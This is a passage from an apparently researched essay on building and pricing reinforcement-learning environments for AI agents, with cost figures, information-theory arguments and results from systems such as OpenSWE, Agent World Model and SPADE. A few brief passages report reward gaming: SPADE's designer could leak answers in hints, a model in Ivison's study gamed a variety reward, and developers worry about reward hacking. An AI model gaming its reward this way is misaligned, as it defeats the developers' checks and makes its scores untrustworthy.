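| 50 TPU-days | Further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The two search rows measure performance at run time, with the network's weights fixed. Using 360 times as much computation adds 10 to 12 percentage points. The search improves the model itself only if someone later trains it on the proofs found.

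In the other two rows, the system produces training data for each problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. Even if AlphaProof never solves the original, it can learn from variants that it sometimes solves. People also contributed 791 examples of how to vary a problem.

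Training also reduced the amount of search needed later. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Distillation is supposed to have this effect, since the network no longer needs search for much of what it previously found by searching.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics. The automatic translator that produced AlphaProof's practice problems was also weakest in that subject, translating 33% of test problems correctly, against more than 75% in algebra and number theory. Poor translations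 may have left AlphaProof with too few good practice problems, or combinatorics may just be harder both to express in Lean and to prove.

AI systems have since moved on from competitions to research. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has worked for days at a time on long-standing open problems and derived a new upper bound on how densely spheres can be packed. That result came from computation at run time. This computation can also improve later models only if OpenAI trains them on the resulting trajectories, and the leading companies seldom disclose such details.

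### Software agents trained on their successes

Lean checks proofs exactly, whereas a test suite can pass a bad patch. In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is stronger when the verifier is stronger, with formal proof systems at the top. Training on filtered trajectories has nevertheless produced strong software agents.

The example with the most complete cost figures is OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python environments that AI agents built from public code changes. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an existing model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times. They kept successful trajectories only from tasks it solved once or twice, which removed the impossible tasks and the easy ones. They also removed trajectories that used a command for downloading newer code, since that code might contain the answer.

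Selection kept about 13,000 trajectories from some 181,000 attempts, or 7%. Building the environments cost $891,000, and sampling and selection cost another $576,000. That is $44 per trajectory kept for sampling and selection alone, or $113 including the environments.

Fu and colleagues trained two models on these trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the standard benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 66.0%. When trained on trajectories from SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of environments, the same models scored 50.2% and 63.4%. The smaller model therefore scored 12.2 points higher with OpenSWE, but the larger model scored only 2.6 points higher. OpenSWE also had more than twice as many tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better environments and how much from more of them.

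In this example, one model learned from another model's successes. A company can catch up cheaply this way, but a company that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy. To improve that model by this method, it has to train the model on the model's own successes.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested that case in a smaller experiment. A 72-billion-parameter model made ten attempts at each task and then trained on its own 6,548 successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%. But the original model's main problem was badly formatted commands, so much of the gain may have come from learning the format rather than getting better at repairing software.

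Marathoner, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with a strong teacher, came close to that teacher on ordinary bug fixes but stayed far behind on the hardest work. The teacher, Kimi K3, produced 40,820 successful trajectories from 53,000 tasks, using three sets of agent software. Marathoner's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 43.8% to 77.5%, against 86.2% for the teacher, although that gain includes the effect of a later round of reinforcement learning. On FrontierSWE, a set of 17 much harder problems, its score rose from 10.2 to 26.4, while the teacher scored 79.8.

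Keeping only the successes also wastes data, especially on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* by Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), discarding failed trajectories improved a model's score by 2.4 points. Keeping the failures but training only on the steps that a judging model considered correct improved it by 3.7 points. A developer can therefore get more from the same rollouts by using more computation to examine them.

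### Can computation create information?

There is a theoretical objection to all of this. Let W be the facts about the world that a model needs, X the data it has, and Y anything that a computer produces from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data can preserve what it reveals about the world or lose some of it, but can never add to it. Trajectories that a model generates from its own weights would then contain nothing that the weights didn't already contain.

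The inequality is a theorem, so the dispute is over what it implies for training. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that the inequality doesn't account for limits on computation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and anyone who knew them could work out the best move in every position with unlimited computing power, so in that sense a trained player knows nothing that the rules don't already imply. But nobody has unlimited computing power, and a person who has just read the rules will lose to the trained player. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of learned strategy in its weights.

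To measure what such a learner gains, the paper defines a quantity called epiplexity. Consider every program that can predict a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the size of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes their sum. A repeated pattern has low epiplexity because a short program predicts it. Random noise also has low epiplexity, because a longer program wouldn't predict it any better. Epiplexity is high when the data contains a lot of structure that a learner with limited time can find and use.

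Computation can increase epiplexity, but doesn't always. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 updates. Each update changed a cell according to its own color and those of its two neighbors. With one update rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With another, they made no progress because the results were effectively random to them. With a third, they kept improving with more compute. The programs that generated the data were almost identical and took the same amount of computation, so the number of FLOP used to generate data is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns is useful for any particular job.

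Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a different reply, which is that successful training loops aren't closed. If Z is the current model and S is a signal from outside, such as a verifier's verdict, the limit on the next model becomes

I(W; Z_next) ≤ I(W; Z) + I(W; S | Z)

The last term is the information the signal adds about the world beyond what the model already contains. Without an outside signal it is zero, and the model can only stay the same or get worse. The paper describes a judging model that was trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It rejected more answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers hadn't changed.

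This explains the value of a test suite whose author knew what a function should return, but it explains chess less well. A model that has memorized the rules could in principle work out every verdict itself, so the last term would be close to zero, yet self-play still improves the model enormously. Explaining chess and much of formal mathematics requires Finzi and colleagues' point about limited computation.

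How far search can go therefore depends on whether the available rules and data determine the answers. The rules of chess determine the best move, and Lean's rules determine whether a proof is valid. But a model that has never encountered a particular hospital's booking system can't work out from its weights what that system does with a duplicate patient record. Someone has to give it the documentation or the code, or let it try the system.

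## The case for people: expert work and real systems as separate inputs

People who doubt that compute is enough think a lot of ordinary work is like the hospital's booking system. In their view, developers have to look outside the model to learn which work matters, what counts as doing it well, how real software and users behave, and what only the people inside an organization know.

Self-play systems choose tasks by difficulty, which is a poor guide to importance. The model that proposes tasks gets the same reward for a puzzle about lists as for a payroll calculation if they are equally hard for the solver. So OpenAI has turned to people who do the work. *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a project called Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers write realistic tasks for hundreds of occupations, including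 soil science and commercial flying. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create more than 1,000 tasks across 44 occupations for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of job tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that creating GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars.

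Standards of good work are also hard to write down. A test suite can show that a patch works, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that, of the many patches that pass, some make better engineering trade-offs than others. GDPval avoids this problem by having experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's.

Real software has quirks that a simulation can easily miss. *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), a Making Mind podcast episode with an engineer who leads this work at Amazon, argues that reproducing every quirk of a website's interface matters more than building simulations in bulk. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about useless website clones blamed "vibe coding", which means letting a language model write the software with little checking. An agent trained on such a clone might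 learn to assume that a button is broken whenever a click does nothing, and so stop looking for its own mistakes.

Using the real website instead requires the owner's permission. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has tightened its limits on scraping data from products such as Gmail. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its spreadsheets and documents, and a rival can't reproduce that data by buying more GPUs. Real-world interaction is also expensive in the sciences, where Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours.

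Some companies will pay for facts held inside organizations. The Information reports that the startup micro1 pays Robby Hogle, who runs a heating and air-conditioning company in Michigan, to test AI models on his vendor invoices, credit applications and payroll for 14 employees. According to Gizmodo, startups that are closing down now sell their old emails and Slack messages as training data for agents. *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from their current or previous jobs so that it can test its models.

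These private facts are the strongest part of the case, because a model can't infer from public text how a particular 14-person firm handles its invoices. The argument from standards is weaker, because models are trained on a great deal of text about good accounting and good code, and can often tell good work from bad. The payments show only that developers currently find it easier to buy this material than to generate it.

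### Building a due-diligence task

Finance is a good example of work without exact answers. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* presents a benchmark of 88 problems on due diligence, a buyer's investigation of a company before acquiring it. Finance professionals write and review all the problems, which draw on anonymized data from real private deals. An attempt can take hundreds of steps.

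Suppose, for example, that the owner of a dental equipment company wants to sell it and reports annual earnings of $10 million. That figure leaves out $1.2 million of legal costs, which the owner describes as a one-off. The buyer plans to pay eight times earnings, so leaving out those costs adds $9.6 million to the price.

An expert who builds this task first has to choose what to test. Adding up the ledger would be too easy for current models. Judging whether a cost will recur is a better choice, because a wrong answer is expensive. A model could suggest a hundred problems in minutes, but it can identify which mistakes have cost buyers money only if someone has written that down. Mechanize, which builds software environments and sells them to leading AI labs, faces the same choice. In its guide for prospective engineers, the company asks for tasks that show current models really lack an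 important ability, and warns newcomers that their first few ideas will probably be too easy.

The task then needs files. The expert might start with the records of a real deal, and a model could change the names, rescale the figures and write extra invoices in the same style. The expert decides which irregularities to keep. Suppose legal costs appear every year, but under three account names, because the company changed bookkeepers twice. If a model tidied the ledger while anonymizing it, the task would lose most of its difficulty.

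Next, the expert writes the request to the agent. Digital Today reports that Stagecraft's guidelines tell contractors to invent a persona based on their own experience and to write as if asking a colleague for real work. Our expert might ask for a two-page memo on whether the $10 million figure is sound, without mentioning legal costs. A model could easily write that request, but deciding how much to leave out is harder because it depends on what a manager would expect a junior analyst to notice unprompted.

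Scoring the memo requires a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth. Suppose the legal costs were $0.6 million, $0.9 million and $1.2 million over three years. One analyst would deduct the latest figure and put earnings at $8.8 million. Another would deduct the average and get $9.1 million. The expert might accept either number if the memo explains the choice, and fail any memo that misses the recurring costs, however polished. A program can check the number, and a judging model can assess the explanation. Models can draft rubrics too, and some companies are trying this, but Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most of them.

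The expert then has a model attempt the task many times and reads the failures, some of which will result from flaws in the task. In one example from Mechanize, the model was instructed to push its work to the main branch. It copied the repository and pushed to the copy, but the verifier checked the original and gave a score of zero. In the due-diligence task, a model might find an email the expert overlooked, showing that all the legal costs came from a patent dispute that has now ended, which would mean the seller was right and the rubric was wrong. A model can run the attempts and sort the failures, but someone still has to decide whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or an improvement on the rubric.

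A second expert may also solve the task without seeing the answer, which shows that the task is possible. Handshake AI, the company that manages the freelancers, reviews Stagecraft's submissions twice, and OpenAI reviews them a third time.

Mechanize's engineers leave most of the coding to AI agents, yet each task still takes an engineer about a week. Checking and repairing the verifier takes most of that time. The company is automating parts of this process but expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams.

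### Why costly rollouts favor costly tasks

Mechanize's staff have also made the best-known economic argument for spending more on each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) start from the fact that every developer with a fixed budget must choose between buying a few carefully built tasks and generating many cheaper ones that teach less and cover a narrower range of work. They predicted in August 2025 that the leading labs would choose quality within about a year and would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

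The prediction rests on an estimate of what a lab spends on compute for each task. An attempt at a task from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark used about 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Newer training tasks used about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting five times longer each year, so the essay assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. It priced them at $15 per million, which is what customers paid for output from Grok 4, a leading model at the time. The reasoning was that a lab could have sold the same computing capacity to customers. With 64 rollouts per task, the cost of one training run is

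500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task

A lab can use the same task in several experiments and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. At the 100,000 tokens typical in 2025, five uses come to $480. According to the essay, this is why spending much less than about $500 on a task was inefficient even then.

Erdil and colleagues treat data and compute as complements: each is worth more when a developer has more of the other. They argue that a lab that will spend $2,400 on compute for a task has little reason to save money on the task itself.

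Spending more compute on each task makes expert work more attractive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if compute were replacing experts. With $2,400 of compute per task, a $100 task costs $2,500 in all and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the $1,000 task is worth buying if it teaches the model at least 1.36 times as much. With only $10 of compute, the totals are $110 and $1,010, and the $1,000 task would have to teach more than nine times as much.

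Mechanize sells the kind of task that the essay tells labs to buy, which is a reason to check the essay's assumptions, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. The $15 price includes the seller's margin, so the lab's own cost is lower. The figures from Fu and colleagues' OpenSWE project work out to about $3.20 per attempt, including selection, compared with $7.50 in the essay. At $3.20 per attempt, 64 rollouts cost about $200, and using the task five times costs about $1,000.

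The essay also asserts that data and compute are complements without measuring it. The equal-compute comparison by He and colleagues supports the claim that data quality matters a lot. But one complement can be necessary and still cost far less than the other.

The bigger gap in the argument is that better tasks may not require people. If a better task is worth an extra $900, a lab could spend that money on an expert, or on compute for a model that writes and tests many drafts. Erdil and colleagues expect the labs to rely on full-time specialists who spend months on a field. The token arithmetic doesn't support this separate claim about how good tasks get made. The evidence for it is that each of Mechanize's tasks still takes a week to make.

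### Prices in 2026

In early 2026, probably in January, Barber and Denain published interviews with people at environment startups, newer AI companies and leading labs. The interviews provide an early check on the forecast. The table combines their figures with Kourabi and Patel's price for a website replica.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
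| Replica of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one environment company | often six or seven figures per quarter |

The difference between the two replicas suggests how much fidelity costs. A lab can reuse a replica for hundreds of tasks and for later models, which spreads out the cost. If a lab used a $300,000 replica for 300 tasks, it would cost $1,000 per task.

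Besides the minimum pass rate of 2% or 3%, interviewees wanted robustness against reward hacking, which they considered most important. One founder said that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up, and that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher had trouble making sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the job. When contractors do that, the lab pays an expert's rate for something it could have produced with its own compute.

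Most of these people build or buy environments for a living, so they have a professional interest in the idea that good ones are scarce. But the buyers would presumably prefer to pay less, and a researcher at one of the newer AI companies confirmed the price range a seller had quoted.

These prices are mostly below the few thousand dollars that Mechanize's staff predicted, although the forecast period had about seven months left. Mechanize's own costs are higher. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers, so a week's work costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 in pay alone. A single lab may pay less than that, since several labs can buy the same task. Barber and Denain heard that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, and four labs could share a $7,000 task for $1,750 each.

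An average price of several thousand dollars is also hard to reconcile with the size of some training sets. Reflection kept nearly a million tasks for one model, which would have cost about $2 billion at $2,000 each. The machine-built environments in OpenSWE cost about $20 each. Labs probably pay thousands of dollars for a small number of tasks and very little for the rest. If so, the forecast was about right for the best tasks and much too high for the average one.

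### Greenblatt's replies

Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will severely limit reinforcement learning. Some people infer that progress will jump once labs get good environments. On this view, labs have already scaled up compute but have been using it to train on bad data.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, rejects that inference in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thinks better environments already drove much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are part of the existing trend. Steady progress normally consists of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. A lab that moves staff to environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful.

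Greenblatt still expects environment quality to matter a lot. He calculates that a twentieth of a large AI company's 2025 budget could provide about $1 billion for environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. His position is compatible with people being a separate input, because he denies only that buying more of their work would make progress suddenly accelerate.

Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. We can't tell from this revision how much of the unexpected progress came from better environments.

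Greenblatt's other reply is that the Mechanize argument is right in direction but overstates average spending per environment, perhaps by a factor of ten. He expects labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because an industry already exists to supply more compute, while spending on environments is hard to increase quickly without waste. He also gives a lower estimate for the cost of compute for one hard software task, $10 to $1,000. One reader of the Redwood Research essay thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

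The available figures fit a large gap between spending on compute and spending on environments better than they fit equal spending. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The ratio of 19 to 1 is only a rough guide, because the figures are for different companies and research compute covers much more than reinforcement learning.

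A tenfold gap in spending doesn't mean that people matter a tenth as much. A lab may spend little on environments because it can't find more good ones to buy, and the shortage would then limit what it can achieve with its compute. It may also spend little because cheap generated tasks are good enough. The totals fit both explanations, but the complaints about quality control make a shortage seem more likely, at least for the more difficult kinds of work.

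Greenblatt also expects models to take over the building of environments gradually. He guessed in 2025 that a good new class of environments takes engineers a few days to build, and that models might manage this mostly alone in about three years. In his 2026 essay, he expects models to have a 50% chance of completing some software projects that would take people years, provided the results can be verified easily and with few resources. For 90% reliability, he expects the limit to be projects that would take people hours or days. Writing an environment's code may often meet the verification condition, but finding out whether its verifier is fair usually doesn't, and Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time on the latter.

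### What the need for experts suggests about the models

Critics also make a broader argument, that the labs' spending on experts is evidence about the models. A new employee can learn a company's invoicing system in a few weeks without anyone writing hundreds of scored exercises. If an AI model needs those exercises, they argue, it is missing an important part of how people learn. They compare agents to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Those systems often worked in a narrow field, but extending them to a new one meant starting the interviews again. If agents have the same limit, covering the economy would be slow and expensive, and no amount of compute would remove the need to go field by field.

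Supporters of the current approach can accept that models learn inefficiently and still expect the approach to work. A large company can find a valuable skill that its models lack, pay for tasks that teach it, add them to the next training run, then move on to another skill. This could automate a great deal of work even if no model learned the way a new employee does. The process would also get cheaper if training in one field helped in others, or if models did more of the work of building tasks.

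How much it would cost depends on how far skills transfer, and the evidence on transfer is mixed. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't transfer well to other abilities. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, however, improved at mathematics after training only on program puzzles. Neither is good evidence on whether practice with invoices helps an agent investigate a company.

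Expert contributions may also lose their value quickly. The blogger andersonbcdefg argues that once models have a skill, the environments that taught it become nearly worthless, because the models can produce unlimited cheap data themselves. The precedent is the low-paid work of writing and ranking chatbot answers, much of which models can now do. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo likewise doubts that the companies selling expert data have any lasting advantage.

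If andersonbcdefg is right, no particular piece of expertise stays scarce, but labs still need people for whatever the models can't yet do. The blogger expects sellers to run out of popular websites to copy and have to build something much harder, such as a realistic simulator for heart surgery. A model could write most of the simulator's software, but building it would still require measurements of how real tissue responds to a scalpel, and surgeons to judge whether an operation had gone well.

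## The middle view: compute multiplies material that people have already made

On the middle view, a model that generates training data needs something from outside itself, but existing material can supply a lot of it, so nobody has to do new work for each task. Much of what an office agent could practice on already exists in writing. Software companies publish product documentation, programmers publish code, and the web holds price lists, timetables and textbooks. Building a heart-surgery simulator, by contrast, would take new measurements.

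OpenSWE already does this for programming by turning each public code change into an environment. Other groups are now trying it for ordinary software, which has no ready-made tests. The main worry is that the existing material is limited. A model can't build environments from documentation that nobody has written, and anything missing from a manual will also be missing from every environment built from it.

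Li and colleagues describe how the field moved from expanding existing tasks to building on real-world material, and then to generating environments from scratch. The systems below differ mainly in how much human material they start with.

### From 100 names to 1,000 applications

Agent World Model starts with only 100 popular internet domain names. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 expand them into descriptions of 1,000 applications. Automatic filters kept applications that store and change data, removed near-duplicates, and limited the most common categories.

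Suppose one of the descriptions is of an online shop. GPT-5 first writes ten requests that a customer might make, such as returning one item from an order of three. It then designs a database with tables for customers, orders and returns, and fills it with invented records, including an order of three items for the return request. Next it lists the operations the requests call for and writes a Python function for each, which the agent can use as a tool. Finally it writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A judging model reads this comparison along with the trajectory and decides the score. Whenever code fails to run, the system sends GPT-5 the error message and has it try again, up to five times.

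The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The whole process costs $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment, that is about 57 cents per environment, compared with about $20 for OpenSWE.

The environments also have bugs. In a sample of 100, one judging model flagged bugs in 74% of them and another in 83%. The two models rated 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. A human engineer would probably fix these bugs, but the work would cost more than 57 cents.

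Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on 526 of the environments. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a benchmark for calling software functions, and from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The BFCLv3 gain came mostly from easy tasks. The model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls, but by only 1.1 on those that need the most.

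The number of environments mattered a lot. When the group trained the smallest model on only 10 environments, its performance got much worse, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those 10. Training on 100 brought large gains, and training on 526 brought more.

### From documentation and real services

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) needs more from people because it starts with written descriptions of software tools. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters read the descriptions, worked out what data the tools must operate on, and wrote Python code for each tool.

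The system then draws a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output could be the second's input, as when one tool finds a customer's ID and another lists that customer's orders. Random walks along the arrows give sequences of tool calls. A model merges sequences, removes redundant calls, and inserts steps that require reasoning, such as adding up the prices that an earlier call returned. As in Absolute Zero, the system gets the answer by running a program. Running the finished sequence changes the database, and the verifier accepts any attempt that leaves the database in the same final state.

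This produced 10 environments with 1,078 tasks. Training on them raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 58.8 to 74.8 on the retail part of τ²-bench and from 26.3 to 76.3 on the telecom part. The model also improved on a Chinese-language benchmark with unseen tools and a different tool-calling format, although all its training data was in English.

The telecom result depends on the model that plays the customer, which is GPT-4.1 in the standard test. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5, the same agent's score rose from 76.3 to 90.4, because the weaker simulated customer sometimes gave wrong information or took wrong actions that made a task impossible. During training, such a mistake would penalize the agent even if it had acted correctly. The group therefore used a judge model to find rollouts where the customer made a mistake, and left those out of the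 training update.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to real products. It collects product requirement documents from various industries, tool documentation from public datasets, and specifications of real MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers an application's functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to software.

A research agent searches the web for real data on each theme, whereas Agent World Model invents its records. The agent organizes the data into files and databases, then searches for more. A coding agent writes the tools and tests for each tool. The system keeps a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests, which isn't a demanding standard. This produces 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. A model then writes tasks for these environments, and the system keeps a task if an agent reaches a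 consistent answer in at least two of five attempts.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained in these environments scored 51.4 on the newer BFCL V4, up from 40.4. Its τ²-bench score rose from 26.2 to 61.8, although the three scores behind the 61.8 average 54.6. As the number of environments grew from zero to 1,978, the average score in four test areas rose from 18.4 to 38.5, with gains slowing after about 500 environments.

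However, before reinforcement learning began, the model had imitated 40,000 trajectories from a much stronger ByteDance model, so some of the gain comes from distillation.

### SPADE: a designer that learns

The models that write the environments in these pipelines are not trained on the results, whereas *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) trains a single language model that serves as both designer and solver. The designer writes each environment as a Python program, extending the proposer's role from single tasks to whole environments. The solver then acts in that environment, often over many turns.

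Each program has two main functions. The first, reset(), sets up a new episode and describes it to the solver. The second, step(), takes the solver's action and returns the result and a reward. In a word-guessing game, for example, reset() would choose a secret word, and step() would take a guess, report which letters are right, and give a reward of 1 for the correct word. This format works for any world whose rules a computer can carry out.

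The designer draws on two sources besides its own weights. One is a collection of 15,000 existing documents. For games these are web pages and textbooks on mathematics and science, and for tool use they are code and its documentation. Every round, the designer builds environments around a fresh sample of these documents. The other source is a memory of earlier environments, annotated with how much the solver stood to learn from each, which lets the designer produce variations on the useful ones.

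The designer also writes a hint of a few sentences for each environment. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference is the heart of the designer's reward:

gap = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one audio-themed task, the solver had to search for the right parameter values. The hint narrowed the search to a range that the solver would otherwise have reached only after repeated failures. The solver's average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35.

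The gap is close to zero if the solver has already mastered a task, because the hint adds nothing. It is also close to zero if the task is broken or far too hard, because the solver fails even with help. A system that measures only difficulty would rate a game decided by a coin toss as ideal, because its pass rate is 50%, but no hint could raise that rate. A large gap therefore identifies tasks that the solver fails because it lacks an idea it can use.

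The gap makes up only 40% of the reward. The other 60% is for difficulty, with full marks when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time and steadily fewer outside that range:

reward = 0.4 × gap + 0.6 × difficulty score

Before this calculation, the system sets negative gaps to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Suppose that the rescaling changes nothing, that the audio task's win rate is also 30%, and that the difficulty score falls to zero at win rates of 0% and 100%. The difficulty score is then 0.75, and the designer earns 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.59.

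On another task, the solver always failed without the hint and always succeeded with it, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. But the difficulty score is zero, so the reward is 0.40. The coin-toss game would earn 0.60, slightly more than the audio task. On these assumptions, the difficulty target affects the reward more than the gap does, and the gap mostly helps to choose among tasks of similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe the gap's purpose similarly.

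The designer could also exploit the reward by writing hints that give away the answer. Its instructions forbid this, but the hint behind the gap of 1 came close. Still, the hints seem to be worth the extra compute. When the group switched to a reward that uses less compute by comparing the solver's score with its recent average on similar tasks, the trained model scored 2.4 points lower.

### What happens without the documents

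Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes. They ran their controls on the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, and scored every version by its average on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles.

| Version | Documents | Memory | Designer learns | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | yes | yes | yes | 58.3 |
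| No documents | no | yes | yes | 53.5 |
| No memory | yes | no | yes | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | yes | no | no | 53.0 |
| No memory, designer doesn't learn | yes | no | no | 40.5 |

Removing the documents reduces the gain by 4.8 points, and removing the memory reduces it by 5.1. These losses add up to 9.9 points, more than the full system's gain of 8.1, so each component helps more when the other is present. We would expect this if the documents and the computation used to adapt to the solver are complements.

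The documents affected variety much more than they affected scores. The group measured variety as the number of effectively different environments in a collection, divided by the collection's size. The result was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without them. Late in training, the designer without documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues add that Ivison (2026) found a similar collapse. In that study, rewarding variety directly didn't solve the problem because the model learned to game the reward, and conditioning on outside documents worked for longest.

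Even so, the version without documents beat the untrained model by 3.3 points, so some improvement was possible without them. That figure overstates the gain, because the table reports each version's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on these same benchmarks. The runs without documents or without memory peaked at around step 111 of 400 and then declined, sometimes falling below the untrained model. The full system still performed well near the end.

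Variety alone was not enough either. The worst version in the table had documents and the most varied environments, at 0.70, yet training on those environments left the model 9.7 points worse than no training. That version lacked both the designer's training and the memory, and no control removed the designer's training alone. The GPT-5.5 control doesn't isolate the effect of that training either, because that control also changes which model writes the environments, removes the memory, and fixes the pool in advance. The full combination worked best, but these controls don't show how much the designer's learning contributed.

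More direct evidence that the designer learned something is that the share of its physics environments that revealed the governing formula in the opening text fell from 25% to 5%, even though its instructions stayed the same.

The gains were also uneven. About 82% of the total improvement came from four of the eight benchmarks, which consist of computer-generated reasoning puzzles similar to the games SPADE trains on. Scores rose by 5.4 points on science questions, 4.1 on coding, and only about 1 on competition mathematics.

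SPADE's tool-use version followed the same pattern. It improved the 30-billion-parameter model by 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the generated ones, by 5.7 on another, and by 3.6 on τ²-bench.

### Three readings of SPADE

Someone who thinks compute suffices can point out that no person wrote or checked any of SPADE's tasks. The same model scored 53.0 when the group trained it on RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people engineered by hand. It scored 5.3 points higher when trained on SPADE's machine-written environments. Training on SPADE also beat training on the GPT-5.5 pool by 5.3 points, although a stronger model wrote that pool.

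Even the documents may support the view that data quality reduces to compute. They came from the kind of collections that developers use for pretraining, so the model had probably already trained on similar text. If so, the documents helped mainly by steering the designer toward subjects that its training had covered but that it would otherwise have neglected, rather than by adding knowledge. A better method of varying the subject might then work without documents.

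Agent World Model gives some support to this idea. It used only 100 names, yet its 1,000 environments stayed varied, with no functions duplicated between them. But its generator, GPT-5, was fixed, and filters removed repetition, while SPADE's designer was trained to maximize a reward. SPADE's collapse may therefore come from training a designer without an anchor, rather than from the lack of documents itself. The two papers measured variety differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

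Someone who thinks people's contribution can't be reduced to compute will point to the six skills that Liu and colleagues chose in advance for the games to exercise, such as spatial reasoning and causal inference. With only two skills, the average score was 53.7 instead of 58.3. The other four therefore added 4.6 points, about as much as 15,000 documents, and the researchers supplied them by writing a short list.

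The instructions to the designer also reflect a good deal of experience. They require that random guessing succeed less than 1% of the time and that good play win in about 10 to 15 turns, and they list common failures, such as a puzzle that merely lets the player guess again. Mechanize's engineers apply this kind of judgment to each task, whereas here somebody wrote it down once and the designer followed it for the whole run.

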